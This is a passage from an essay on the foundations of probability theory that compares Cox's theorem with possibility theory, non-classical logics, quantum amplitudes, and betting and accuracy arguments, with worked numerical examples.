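| Probability | product | 1 − x | sum |
| Norton's complete ignorance | smaller | 1 − x | no function |
| Possibility | smaller, or product | no function | larger |

Moriba Jah's *The Geometry of Knowing* gives a Cox-style treatment of possibility theory that takes the smaller number for AND and 1 − x for NOT, and derives the larger number for OR. The derivation mistakenly uses the plausibility of "not A" by itself where the rule for AND requires the plausibility of "not A" supposing "not B". The three rules can hold together only if every statement is either certain or impossible. If A has plausibility x, then "not A" has 1 − x, and because "A or not A" is certain, the larger of the two must be 1. Possibility theory avoids this by not calculating the possibility of "not A" from the possibility of A, and by using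 necessity as a second number.

As the table shows, some versions of possibility theory use the product for AND. If the Knave is assumed innocent, these versions rescale the remaining possibilities so that the largest is 1. Alice's possibility becomes 0.2/0.7 = 0.29, and multiplying it by 0.7, the possibility that the Knave is innocent, gives 0.2 again. This rule for AND is smooth and strictly increasing, so only the premise about NOT excludes these versions from Cox's theorem. They violate that premise because, when the Knave's guilt has possibility 1, his innocence can have any possibility from 0 to 1.

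Caticha's derivation does not use NOT, so it has to exclude possibility theory another way. Possibility theory's rule for OR, taking the larger of two numbers, is associative, and both rules for AND distribute over it. Only the smoothness condition excludes it, because this rule also has a kink where the two numbers are equal. Caticha says that if the functions needed kinks or discontinuities, "we would probably feel justified in throwing the whole scheme away". His claim to have found the only consistent representation of AND and OR therefore depends on a preference for smooth functions.

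### Is strict increase a demand of reason?

A kink is not obviously irrational, since the lower of two prices has one and still changes only a little when either price does. There is a better argument for requiring strict increase. A promise that pays if the first roll of a die is a six is better than one that pays only if the first two rolls are both sixes, because it pays whenever the other does and in other cases too. But if a six has the same possibility on each roll, the smaller-of-two rule makes the two outcomes equally possible. Both also have necessity 0, so anyone who valued the promises by these numbers alone would exchange the better one for the worse.

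The difference grows as chains get longer. If each of ten unrelated steps has possibility 0.7, the whole chain also has possibility 0.7, whereas if each step had probability 0.7, the chain would have probability of about 0.03. An engineer who used the smaller-of-two rule to judge whether all ten steps would succeed would be far too confident.

But possibility can measure something else. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes the mathematical difference as optimisation in place of integration. Possibility depends on the best case for a statement, while probability adds up all the cases. Someone who only wants to know what the evidence has not ruled out may reasonably judge a story by its least possible step. They may also have only a rough ranking, such as "quite possible" and "barely possible", which is enough to find the smaller of two values but not to multiply them. Strict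 increase is therefore a reasonable demand on numbers that guide bets or predict how often things fail, but it does not follow from logic alone.

Consistency doesn't single out probability here. *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (2026) defines a family of calculi whose rules for AND are associative and commutative and never reverse an order, and possibility theory is one of them. In *Has anyone done the analog of Cox's Theorem for belief function theories*, a mailing list contributor asked whether other qualitative requirements would lead inevitably to belief functions or possibility theory. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) gives a partial answer for possibility theory. It shows that certain conditions on updating possibilities with data, including that successive updates be consistent with each other, determine the update rule apart from one constant.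 Bissiri and colleagues had proposed counterparts of these conditions for probabilities, so probability and possibility theory each have their own uniqueness theorem.

### Two numbers and quantum amplitudes

In *Origin of Complex Quantum Amplitudes and Feynman's Rules* (2009), Goyal, Knuth and Skilling asked what symmetries like those behind probability imply when each item has two numbers. Their items are sequences of measurement outcomes, such as the results when a silver atom passes through three magnets, rather than statements. They assume that a pair of real numbers represents each sequence, and that the sequence's probability is a continuous function of both numbers.

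Sequences combine in two ways. Two sequences combine in series when the second begins with the outcome at which the first ends. They combine in parallel when they differ in one outcome and a coarser detector registers that one of the two outcomes occurred, but not which. Grouping does not affect the result of either operation, and order does not affect the result of parallel combination. Series combination distributes over parallel combination.

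Goyal and colleagues derive the rules for pairs in three steps:

1. A theorem of Aczél and Hosszú, the counterpart of the theorem for single numbers, turns parallel combination into addition: (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) give (a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂).
2. The distributive laws make series combination a kind of multiplication with eight unknown coefficients. Associativity and a change of scale reduce this to five possible forms.
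3. The link with probability leaves only one form, (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁), which is how complex numbers multiply. The probability is proportional to a₁² + a₂².

These are Richard Feynman's rules for quantum amplitudes. Caticha and Yoel Tikochinsky had earlier derived them by similar arguments, but both assumed complex numbers from the start.

Suppose an atom can take two routes to a detector, and each route has a pair of numbers whose squares sum to 0.25, the probability for that route alone. When both routes are open, the pairs add. If both pairs are (0.5, 0), the total is (1, 0) and the probability is 1. If the second pair is (0, 0.5) instead, the probability is 0.5, and if it is (−0.5, 0), the probability is 0. The combined probability can therefore be calculated from the two pairs but not from the two separate probabilities. The scalar assumption fails here because the quantities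 that combine are pairs, but the premise that the parts determine the whole still holds.

The choice of two numbers is an assumption. Goyal and colleagues motivate it with the idea that describing a physical system takes twice as many quantities as one measurement can reveal, which they connect with Niels Bohr's principle of complementarity. *The relativistic reason for quantum probability amplitudes* (2025) notes that the derivation also needs "mild regularity". One example is the assumption that the operations on pairs are continuous. *Local Uniqueness of the Born Rule on Categories with Complex-Weighted Morphisms* (2026) takes complex numbers as given and derives only the rule for probabilities. It credits Goyal and colleagues with answering the earlier question of why the numbers should be complex.

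A physicist who knows both numbers in a quantum pair exactly still calculates one probability from them. The second number does not record doubt or a lack of evidence, so the result does not support Shafer's or Walley's reasons for using two numbers to express a degree of belief.

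## Must plausible reasoning rest on classical logic?

Cox's derivation assumes that logically equivalent statements are equally plausible, and classical logic determines which statements are equivalent. Some of these equivalences are disputed.

The equation S(S(x)) = x holds because classical logic treats "not not A" as the same statement as A. Holik, Plastino and Sáenz (2018), in *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories*, point out that Cox also used De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B" and "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B". The resulting rules give "A or not A" probability 1, in line with the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its denial is true.

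Intuitionistic logic rejects excluded middle. It accepts an "or" statement only when there is a way to establish one of its parts. Suppose somebody proves that Alice and the Knave did not both steal the Queen's tarts. An intuitionist will not conclude "Alice is innocent or the Knave is innocent" until there is a way to tell which. Intuitionists therefore reject the second De Morgan law, and they also reject double negation.

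Intuitionists can't make Cox's axiom for NOT acceptable by dropping the equation S(S(x)) = x. Even in intuitionistic logic, denying a statement three times is equivalent to denying it once, so S(S(S(x))) = S(x). If S is strictly decreasing, it gives different numbers different values, so S(S(x)) must still equal x. Intuitionists therefore have to give up the function S.

### Vague statements

The philosopher Mark Colyvan argues in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* that the theorem's logical assumptions prevent it from showing that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. According to Van Horn, Colyvan objects to the requirement that equivalent statements be equally plausible and logical truths be maximally plausible. Colyvan's reason is that this requirement presumes the law of excluded middle.

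Colyvan (2008) argues in *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?* that some uncertainty is not probabilistic. A blog post about this article, Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment*, illustrates the point with a man who is 178 cm tall. We can know his height exactly and still not know whether to call him tall. If he is a borderline case, perhaps neither "he is tall" nor "he is not tall" is true, and it is unclear why their plausibilities should add up to 1. The post applies the same argument to the claim that biodiversity is declining in an ecosystem, since both "biodiversity" and the limits of an ecosystem are vague.

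Other words are indeterminate in a different way. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses whether "heavier than", as people used it before Newton, meant having more mass or more weight. Two kilograms of iron on the Moon have more mass than one kilogram on Earth but weigh less, and nothing about the iron settles whether the two kilograms are "heavier than" the one in the old sense.

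One reply is that people should speak more precisely. In a 1990 book on risk analysis, Morgan and Henrion claim that linguistic imprecision is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". Colyvan pointed out that this claim itself contains at least four vague terms.

A better reply is that we need to make precise only the question we have to answer. An agency deciding whether to protect a wetland can ask whether fewer than 40 bird species will breed inside a mapped boundary in ten years. That will be either true or false, so Cox's theorem can apply to the agency's uncertainty about it, though not to the choice of 40. Van Horn accepts this limit because he aims to extend classical logic and does not try to cover intuitionistic logic.

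This reply defends most uses of probability but concedes Colyvan's main point that the theorem does not cover every kind of uncertainty. Colyvan's stronger claim is more doubtful. He argues that vague language requires non-probabilistic methods because nobody can adequately defend classical logic for it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, for example, argues that "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. If so, whether the man is tall is an ordinary unknown fact.

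### Probability without excluded middle

Knuth and Skilling do not use NOT, so doubts about double negation do not affect their sum rule for statements that exclude each other. That rule relies on the associativity of OR, which intuitionists accept. The rule for overlapping statements A and B needs more than associativity. Its usual proof divides B into "A and B" and "B but not A", which assumes that A is either true or false.

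In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, Weatherson shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Take two unrelated statements, P and Q. Give the value 1 to everything that follows from "P or Q" in intuitionistic logic, and 0 to everything else. Then P and Q each have the value 0, although "P or Q" has the value 1. These values obey the sum rule for statements that exclude each other. In classical logic they would break it, because "P or Q" is equivalent to "P, or Q but not P", whose two parts exclude each other and both have the value 0.

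Weatherson therefore assumes the general rule directly:

p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B).

The other axioms are that contradictions have probability 0, logical truths have probability 1, and no statement is more probable than anything it implies. These axioms give ordinary probability when the logic is classical, but with intuitionistic logic, "A or not A" can have a probability below 1.

For example, suppose an inquiry has a 0.3 probability of establishing that the Knave stole the tarts and a 0.2 probability of establishing that he did not. Otherwise, nobody will ever find out. If we count a statement as true only when somebody establishes it, "the Knave did it" has probability 0.3, "the Knave did not do it" has 0.2, and "he did it or he did not" has 0.5. The sum rule holds, but no function S can give the probability of "he did not do it" from the probability of "he did it", because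 0.3 would go with 0.7 instead of 0.2 if the inquiry were certain to reach an answer.

Like belief functions, this lets someone with little evidence give low numbers to both a statement and its denial, but it keeps the addition rule. It makes most sense when what matters is whether anyone will find out. Weatherson, following Gilbert Harman, gives the example of bets on whether a suspect committed a murder. These bets pay only if the truth comes out. The approach makes less sense if we want to know what happened to the tarts, since the Knave's guilt does not seem to depend on whether anyone investigates.

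Changing the logic also changes how people learn about "if" statements. Jehle and Weatherson prove that, with classical probability, learning that something appears to be true cannot raise the probability of "if it appears to be true, it is true". Suppose a wall will look red with probability 0.5, and if it looks red, it is red with probability 0.9. Classically, "if it looks red, it is red" counts as true whenever the wall does not look red, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. It falls to 0.9 once we learn that the wall looks red.

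Now suppose the other 0.5 is the probability that nobody ever looks, and we again count only what somebody establishes. If nobody looks, nobody establishes the "if" statement, so its probability starts at 0.45. When somebody sees that the wall looks red, the probability rises to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

Goertzel (2018), in *Cost-Based Intuitionist Probabilities on Spaces of Graphs, Hypergraphs and Theorems*, applies Knuth and Skilling's symmetries to Heyting algebras, the lattices that correspond to intuitionistic logic. The argument assumes that any valuation that respects the lattice's order can be regraded so that the sum rule holds. Respecting the order is not enough, because Knuth and Skilling's axiom 1 also restricts the numbers assigned to elements that the lattice does not rank relative to each other.

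### When the distributive law fails

Quantum logic keeps double negation and excluded middle but gives up the distributive law. Holik, Plastino and Sáenz (2012), in *A discussion on the origin of quantum probabilities*, illustrate this with a firefly in a room. One experiment tests whether it shines on the left, on the right or not at all, and another whether it shines at the front, at the back or not at all. The two experiments cannot be done at once.

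"Front or back" is then the same statement as "the firefly shines", so "left and (front or back)" is "left". But neither experiment can establish "left and front" or "left and back". In this lattice both are contradictions, and joining them with OR gives another contradiction instead of "left".

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for left, 0.1 for right, 0.6 for front, 0.2 for back and 0.2 for no light, so that each experiment's probabilities add up to 1. In this lattice, "left or front" means the strongest statement that follows from "left" and also from "front". That statement is "the firefly shines", which has probability 0.8. The usual rule for OR adds the probabilities of "left" and "front" and subtracts that of "left and front", which would give 0.7 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.3. Probabilities still add for "left" and "right" because "left" implies "not right", but "left" does not imply "not front".

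Cox's method still works with addition restricted in this way. Holik and colleagues derive the sum rule from the associativity of OR, and p(not A) = 1 − p(A) follows. For quantum systems with at least three dimensions, Andrew Gleason's theorem then shows that the probabilities must follow the Born rule. Extending the sum rule to infinitely many statements would also require a continuity axiom like Terenin and Draper's. Holik and colleagues derive only prior probabilities, so they do not obtain a product rule.

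In their later paper, Holik and colleagues describe a quantum state as a collection of ordinary probability distributions, one for each possible experiment. Within one experiment, the statements obey classical logic and Cox's theorem applies. With a real firefly, somebody could look at all four corners at once and use a single distribution, but no experiment measures a particle's spin in two different directions at once. Physicists can use classical logic to reason about what an instrument will show, but they can't put the results of incompatible experiments into one Boolean lattice.

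### "All" and "some"

Cox's theorem concerns propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on the Meaningness site, David Chapman objects that this is only a small part of logic, and blames Jaynes for suggesting otherwise. "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" together imply "Socrates is mortal". Propositional logic represents these statements as three unrelated letters, so it cannot show why the third follows from the first two. Predicate logic can, because it has variables, relations and the quantifiers "all" and "some".

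If there are finitely many objects, we can do without quantifiers. For three rolls of a die, "every roll is even" means "the first roll is even AND the second is even AND the third is even", and "some roll is even" means the same with OR in place of AND. Van Horn uses this method to translate Carnap's finite languages into propositional logic.

Chapman's example is the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father and 0.99 that Harold is, while the probability that Arthur and Harold are the same animal is 0.01. Chapman asks how this should change our belief in the generalisation, and says that reasoning from particular cases to general statements is outside the scope of probability theory.

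But by the sum rule, the probability that at least one of the three findings is wrong is at most 0.03. If all three are right, Edward has two fathers and the generalisation is false, so the probability of the generalisation is also at most 0.03. Anyone more confident of it than that must reject at least one of the three numbers.

This calculation still uses predicate logic to show that Edward's having two fathers contradicts the generalisation. Chapman is right that probability theory does not supply such implications. However, A and B in Cox's sum and product rules can be any statements, including ones with quantifiers.

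Chapman also asks what it would mean to be 80 per cent sure that every snark has a 40 per cent chance of being a boojum. We can make sense of this, but to find the probability that the next snark is a boojum, we also need to know its chance of being one if the claim is false. If that chance is 90 per cent, the probability is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5.

Statements about infinitely many objects are harder to handle. Suppose there are infinitely many ravens, and the probability that the first n are black falls towards 0.3 as n grows. The finite sum and product rules then allow "all ravens are black" to have any probability from 0 to 0.3. A continuity axiom like Terenin and Draper's would fix it at 0.3.

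Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, constructs a logic in which AND can join infinitely many sentences, as long as they can be listed one after another. The logic has nine rules for deriving probabilities. Its models are probability distributions over structures. A structure specifies, for example, which animals exist and which is the father of which. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the structures in which it is true.

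Swanson proves a completeness theorem: the probabilities one can derive from given premises are exactly those that hold in every model of the premises. Predicate logic is a special case of the system, and one can turn any probability space with its random variables into a model. The system can express all of modern mathematics, and Swanson also uses it to formulate the principle of indifference precisely.

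This answers Chapman's complaint that probability theory cannot express relationships between objects, at least if we count Swanson's logic as part of probability theory. But Swanson takes modern probability theory as given and looks for the logic behind it, so the work does not extend Cox's argument in the same way.

### Theorems that nobody has proved

If logically equivalent statements must be equally plausible, every theorem must have probability 1, because it is equivalent to a truism such as "the roll is a six or it is not". This applies even if nobody has proved the theorem. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

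For example, given the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7" is equivalent either to a truism or to a contradiction, so its probability must be 1 or 0. Nobody has computed that digit, so 1/10 seems a sensible degree of belief. But someone who says 1/10 is breaking the rules of probability, and has no way of finding out which of the two permitted numbers to use instead.

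Propositional logic lets us avoid this by representing "the digit is a 7" as a single letter. We can then assign it a probability of 1/10, but only because we have left out everything that connects the letter with π. Van Horn requires the premise to include the intended meaning of a symbol, and enough arithmetic in the premise would force the probability to 1 or 0. A more expressive language therefore makes logical omniscience more demanding, because it captures more of these connections.

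Even propositional logic can require more computation than a real reasoner can do. A formula with 300 letters has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ truth assignments, far too many to check one at a time. Shortcuts often exist, but no known method is fast for every formula.

Even if we require equal plausibility only for obviously equivalent statements, such as "A and B" and "B and A", the reasoner must still be omniscient, because a long proof is made of short, obvious steps. If no step changes the plausibility, the whole proof can't change it either. To avoid omniscience, we have to limit the requirement to equivalences that the reasoner has worked out.

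But then Bayes' theorem no longer describes everything the reasoner learns. When the reasoner computes the digit, their probability that it is 7 changes from 1/10 to 1 or 0. Under the full requirement, the result of the computation had probability 1 from the start, so learning it would change nothing.

This excludes much of the plausible reasoning that Pólya found in mathematics, where a conjecture becomes more credible as its consequences turn out to be true. As Swanson notes, this weak syllogism holds in probability theory only if neither the conjecture nor its consequence starts with probability 0 or 1. A conjecture that can be proved or refuted never meets that condition, because its probability is 1 or 0 before anyone tests it.

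Someone who doesn't know a particular digit of π can sensibly use the sum rule by giving each of the ten possible values a probability of 1/10. These probabilities add up to 1, and "the digit is even" gets 1/2. Cox's theorem doesn't justify this use of the rule, because it assumes a reasoner who already gives the correct digit probability 1.

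## Do betting and accuracy arguments get by with weaker assumptions?

Two rival arguments try to show something Cox did not, that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability are worse off for it. In the betting argument, such people will accept bets that are sure to lose money. In the accuracy argument, their beliefs are further from the truth than they need to be, whatever the truth is. De Finetti gave versions of both. Neither argument needs the density assumption, so both apply even to a single roll of a die.

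### Tickets on a die

De Finetti measured someone's degree of belief in a statement by the price at which they would buy or sell a promise of money, such as a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. Philosophers call degrees of belief credences, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this way of measuring them the betting interpretation. If your credence in "even" is 0.6, you would buy or sell a ticket on it for £0.60.

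If your credence in "odd" is also 0.6, you will pay £1.20 for one ticket of each kind. Exactly one will pay out, so you lose £0.20 however the die lands. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. According to the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose credences break the rules of probability will accept one, given the betting interpretation. People whose credences obey the rules never will, because they accept only trades with an expected payoff of at least zero, and no collection of such trades can lose in every case.

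The product rule requires a conditional ticket, whose seller refunds the price if the supposition turns out false. Suppose tickets pay £30, and you price "above three" at £15 and "even, supposing above three" at £20. The product rule requires a price of £10 for "even and above three", but you choose £12. An opponent sells you that ticket, then buys from you the conditional ticket and two thirds of a ticket on "above three". Your gains and losses are:

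| Roll | "Even and above three" | Conditional ticket | Two thirds of "above three" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6 | +£18 | −£10 | −£10 | −£2 |
| 5 | −£12 | +£20 | −£10 | −£2 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | −£12 | £0 | +£10 | −£2 |

The betting argument uses neither Cox's function F nor the associativity equation. Cox also needed many statements to get a range of values, but here money provides that range because a ticket can be for any amount.

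The same method works against Halpern's measure on twelve faces. Even with conditional tickets that pay £1 million, someone using his measure would lose less than a fiftieth of a penny if the roll were 10, 11 or 12, and would break even otherwise.

### One price, and prices that add

The betting argument assumes that you have one price for both buying and selling. This is the scalar assumption expressed in money, and much of the argument for the NOT rule depends on it. Selling a ticket on "even" for £0.50 has the same result as buying one on "odd" for £0.50, since either way you gain £0.50 if the roll is odd and lose £0.50 if it is even. If your credences in "even" and "odd" were both 0.6, you would buy the "odd" ticket but refuse to sell the "even" one. Someone who uses lower and upper probabilities can consistently refuse both trades, so the argument doesn't affect them.

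The betting argument also assumes that the price of a pair of bets is the sum of their separate prices. A ticket on "Alice" and a ticket on "the Knave" together pay the same as a ticket on "Alice or the Knave". If equal payoffs must have equal prices, the sum rule follows. The argument therefore comes close to assuming addition, which Knuth and Skilling derive from order and associativity.

A bettor can reject this assumption without being sure to lose. Suppose you price tickets on "Alice", "the Knave" and "no one" at £0.20 each, and a ticket on any two of them at £0.80. If you sell all three single tickets at those prices, you receive £0.60 and pay out £1. But you could consider your whole position before each sale:

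1. You sell "Alice" for £0.20.
2. Selling "the Knave" too would be like having sold "Alice or the Knave", which you price at £0.80, so you ask for another £0.60.
3. Selling "no one" would make you certain to pay out £1, so you ask for another £0.20.

You have now received £1 and lose nothing, although your original prices were not probabilities.

Real people's prices often don't add. In an example from the textbook, you have £1.50, the bus fare is £1.70, and without the bus you face a long walk in the rain. It makes sense to stake your £1.50 on a coin toss that pays £1.70, although you lose £0.65 on average. The last 20 pence is worth a lot to you only because you already have the rest.

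The textbook therefore rejects the betting interpretation. It also questions why a possible loss should count against a belief. A bettor might exploit people with inconsistent credences, but a benefactor might reward them for the same credences, and nobody would take the reward as evidence that the credences were rational.

The textbook's improved argument imagines someone with your beliefs who wants only money, values every pound equally and always maximises expected payoff. If this person accepts a guaranteed loss, something about them is irrational. Their desires are strange but consistent, and they choose correctly given their beliefs, so the beliefs you share with them must be at fault.

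But "maximise expected payoff" is ambiguous for someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6. If they value a ticket on "even" at 0.6 × £1 = £0.60, then £0.55 looks like a good price. If they instead weigh the net results, they gain £0.45 with credence 0.6 and lose £0.55 with credence 0.6, which comes to −£0.06, so they should refuse. By the second method they would pay at most £0.50 for each ticket, and the Dutch book disappears. The improved argument therefore still needs an assumption about how credences determine prices.

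### Distance from the truth

The accuracy argument replaces money with a penalty for being far from the truth. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980) describes de Finetti's version in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*. A credence of x gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false, and the penalties for different statements are added together.

With credences of 0.6 in "even" and 0.6 in "odd", the total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever comes up. With 0.5 in each, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. You can therefore work out before the die lands that the second pair dominates the first, meaning it does better in every case.

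Plotting the credences in "even" and "odd" as a point shows why. The truth is at (1, 0) if the roll is even and at (0, 1) if it is odd, and the pairs that obey the rules of probability form the line segment between these two points. For any point off the segment, the nearest point on it is closer to both ends. With more statements, the segment becomes a solid with flat sides and one corner for each way the facts could be. For any credences outside the solid, some point in it is closer to every corner, whereas no credences dominate those in the solid.

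The result depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose the penalty for a credence x is its distance from the truth, which is 1 − x for a true proposition and x for a false one. Then (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) both get a total penalty of 1. For the three possibilities about the tarts, a credence of 1/3 in each gives a total of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.33, while a credence of 0 in each gives only 1. Here the credences that break the sum rule dominate the ones that obey it.

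Defenders of the argument exclude this score by requiring scores to be strictly proper. Under such a score, anyone whose credences are probabilities expects their own credences to get a lower penalty than any others. Squared error meets this condition, but plain distance rewards exaggeration. If your probability for "even" is 0.6, your expected penalty under plain distance is 0.48 if you report 0.6, but 0.40 if you report 1. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) extended the dominance result from squared error to proper scores in general.

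Requiring a score to suit people who already use probabilities needs a justification, because someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could ask for the same treatment. Ajalloeian thinks that requiring strict propriety begs the question. *The dialectics of accuracy arguments for probabilism* adds that the usual reasons for propriety should lead a person who rejects probabilities to a stronger condition, which is incompatible with the rest of the accuracy argument. A defender therefore needs a reason for strict propriety that does not assume credences should be probabilities. *Accuracy and Calibration*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a new argument that every legitimate measure of accuracy comes from a strictly proper score.

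### Lindley's theorem

In 1982 Lindley proved a result that does not require strict propriety. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) lists the assumptions behind Lindley's result: penalties add across statements, no other credences dominate yours, one value stands for certain truth and a lower one for certain falsehood, and penalties change smoothly with the credence. Plain distance fails the last condition because it has a kink at the truth.

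Let a(x) be the rate at which the penalty for a true statement changes with the credence x, and b(x) the same rate for a false statement. Lindley's conclusion is that your credences obey the rules of probability once you apply the function

P(x) = b(x) / (b(x) − a(x)).

The rule for NOT shows how this works. Suppose your credences are x in A and y in "not A", and you change them by small amounts h and k. If A is true, the total penalty changes by a(x)h + b(y)k. If A is false, it changes by b(x)h + a(y)k. If a(x)a(y) and b(x)b(y) differ, some choice of h and k makes both changes negative, so other credences dominate yours. Undominated credences must therefore satisfy a(x)a(y) = b(x)b(y), which rearranges to P(x) + P(y) = 1.

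For squared error, a(x) is 2(x − 1) and b(x) is 2x, so P(x) = x and the credences themselves must be probabilities. With fourth-power penalties, P(x) = x³/(x³ + (1 − x)³). For a fair die, someone scored this way should report 0.5 for "even" but 0.369 for each face. The reports for the six faces add up to 2.21, but P converts each 0.369 to 1/6.

Like Cox's theorem, Lindley's leads to probability only up to a change of scale, but the scale is determined by the score rather than freely chosen. Molinari reports two readings of this result from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. If only the order of credences matters, the change of scale makes no difference, and Lindley has shown that probability is unavoidable. If the numbers themselves matter, he has shown how much more one must assume to get ordinary probabilities.

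Lindley also concluded that belief functions and possibility theory fail his test. In *Reply to Shafer* (1981), he says that Shafer's procedure is inadmissible under any scoring rule. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers disagree in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* (1991), and show that large classes of belief functions pass. For example, squaring every probability for a fair die produces a belief function, with a weight of 1/36 on each face and 1/18 on each pair of faces. Some scoring rule makes these values admissible, because they are probabilities on another scale. But this does not help Shafer express ignorance by assigning belief 0 to both heads and tails, because no scale on which 0 stands for certain falsehood can make the two probabilities add up to 1.

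Goodman and colleagues also found that if penalties combine in some way other than addition, admissible credences may not be probabilities on any scale. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, nevertheless drops additivity and still reaches probability, because he keeps strict propriety. With suitable assumptions about smoothness or continuity, the results fit together like this:

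| Do penalties add? | Must the score be strictly proper? | Credences that nothing dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Probabilities |
| Yes | No | Probabilities on some scale |
| No | Yes | Probabilities |
| No | No | Not always probabilities on any scale |

The accuracy argument can therefore do without either additive penalties or strict propriety, but not both.

### Symmetry or cost?

In *Foundations of Inference*, Knuth and Skilling say that justifications based on betting or loss functions are weaker than their own and "can be discarded as unnecessary". They think supporting a strong argument with a weak one is a tactical error, because a sceptic can cast doubt on the strong one by refuting the weak one. They also think people need the probability calculus before they can work out rational bets.

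Lindley took almost the opposite view. In his reply to Shafer, he asked how we can understand a number that is supposed to measure belief except through behaviour. He valued de Finetti's score partly because it gives each number a practical meaning, since the person knows how reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 will change their penalty.

Knuth and Skilling are right that betting adds no rigour, since the Dutch book argument needs assumptions about prices that are at least as strong as their axioms. But they also want each axiom to be intolerable to deny, and showing what people would lose by denying it can explain why. For example, the best reason for requiring strict increase in Cox's rule for AND was that people might otherwise make a bad trade.

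### Would the practice survive without the theorem?

Lindley also defended probability on the practical ground that "it works". He knew of no case in which its testable predictions had failed. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he challenged supporters of fuzzy logic and belief functions to find anything their methods could do that probability could not do better.

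If this defence is right, people could go on weighing evidence by probability even if Cox's theorem failed completely. A counterexample would show that some other system is possible, but not that it is better or even usable. The measure in Halpern's counterexample, for instance, is almost the same as probability. Until somebody finds a general method that clearly does better, a gap in a proof is a poor reason to give up probability. Mathematicians similarly used calculus successfully for well over a century before anyone made its foundations rigorous.

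This is a good defence of the practice, but it does not replace the theorem. Success with dice and insurance is weaker evidence that the practice works for single events like the one outside the jeweller's shop, where there is no long record to check. The defence also gives no reason to think a better method is impossible, which a uniqueness theorem is supposed to provide.

### How many arguments are there?

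Lindley treated the number of derivations as support in itself. In a conference talk, Lindley (1990) listed proofs by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage, Harold Jeffreys and de Finetti, and spoke of "the inevitability of probability". In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) again appealed to the "many demonstrations" that uncertainties must combine by the rules of probability.

The betting and accuracy arguments should not count as independent demonstrations. *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence* notes that de Finetti's two arguments lead to the same notion of coherence, and gives conditions under which they still agree when his score is replaced by another strictly proper one. In *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, Nau analyses both bets and scores with a single theorem about separating a point from a solid.

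In the die example, moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers each credence by 0.1 and reduces the penalty by 0.02. The same changes in credence give the stakes for a set of losing bets. Suppose you buy one ticket that pays £0.10 on "even" and another that pays £0.10 on "odd". At prices based on your original credences, they cost £0.12 together and return £0.10, so you lose £0.02.

Cox's and Knuth's proofs are mathematically different, but some of their premises have close counterparts in the other two arguments:

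| | Cox | Knuth and Skilling | Betting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | One plausibility | One value | One price for buying and selling | One credence to score |
| Source of the sum rule | Function for NOT, and consistency | Associativity and strict order | Prices that add | Additive penalties or strict propriety |
| Source of the product rule | Function for AND, and associativity | Associativity along a chain | Refunds if the supposition is false | No penalty if the supposition is false |
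| Source of enough values | Many statements | Unlimited copies of atoms | Tickets of any size | Credences on a continuous scale |

The usual betting and accuracy arguments also assume classical logic, since every ticket either pays or does not, and every statement is scored as true or false. They require logical omniscience too. If the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, anyone who charges £0.10 for a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7 is certain to lose £0.90, even though nobody could have known this.

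De Finetti also hoped to derive probabilities from comparisons alone, such as being more confident of rain than of snow. The natural conditions on such comparisons were not enough. The missing condition applies to two lists of paired statements that contain the same number of true statements whichever possibility holds. The statements in one list cannot then all rank below their partners in the other. This condition expresses additivity without numbers, and the comparisons in the five-sector spinner example violate it.

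The betting and accuracy arguments lead to the rules of probability without assuming density or Cox's functions, so the gap Halpern found is a weak reason to doubt the rules themselves. But someone who thinks a degree of belief needs two numbers, or who rejects classical logic, has the same objection to all four arguments, so the agreement among the arguments gives that person no new reason to change their mind.

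## What do the theorems settle for scientific inference?

A scientist who accepts the premises of Cox's theorem knows how probabilities must combine, but still has to choose a set of hypotheses, a prior for each, and the probability of the data under each, called the likelihood.

Suppose an experiment succeeds in seven of ten attempts, and each attempt succeeds independently with the same unknown chance θ. If every value of θ is equally probable beforehand, the probability of success on the next attempt is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67. A Beta(20,20) prior gives more probability to values near 1/2, as if we had started with the uniform prior and already seen 19 successes and 19 failures. With this prior, the probability of success on the next attempt is (7 + 20)/(10 + 40), or 0.54. The probability that θ is above 1/2, which would make success more likely than failure, is 0.89 with the uniform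 prior and 0.72 with the Beta(20,20) prior.

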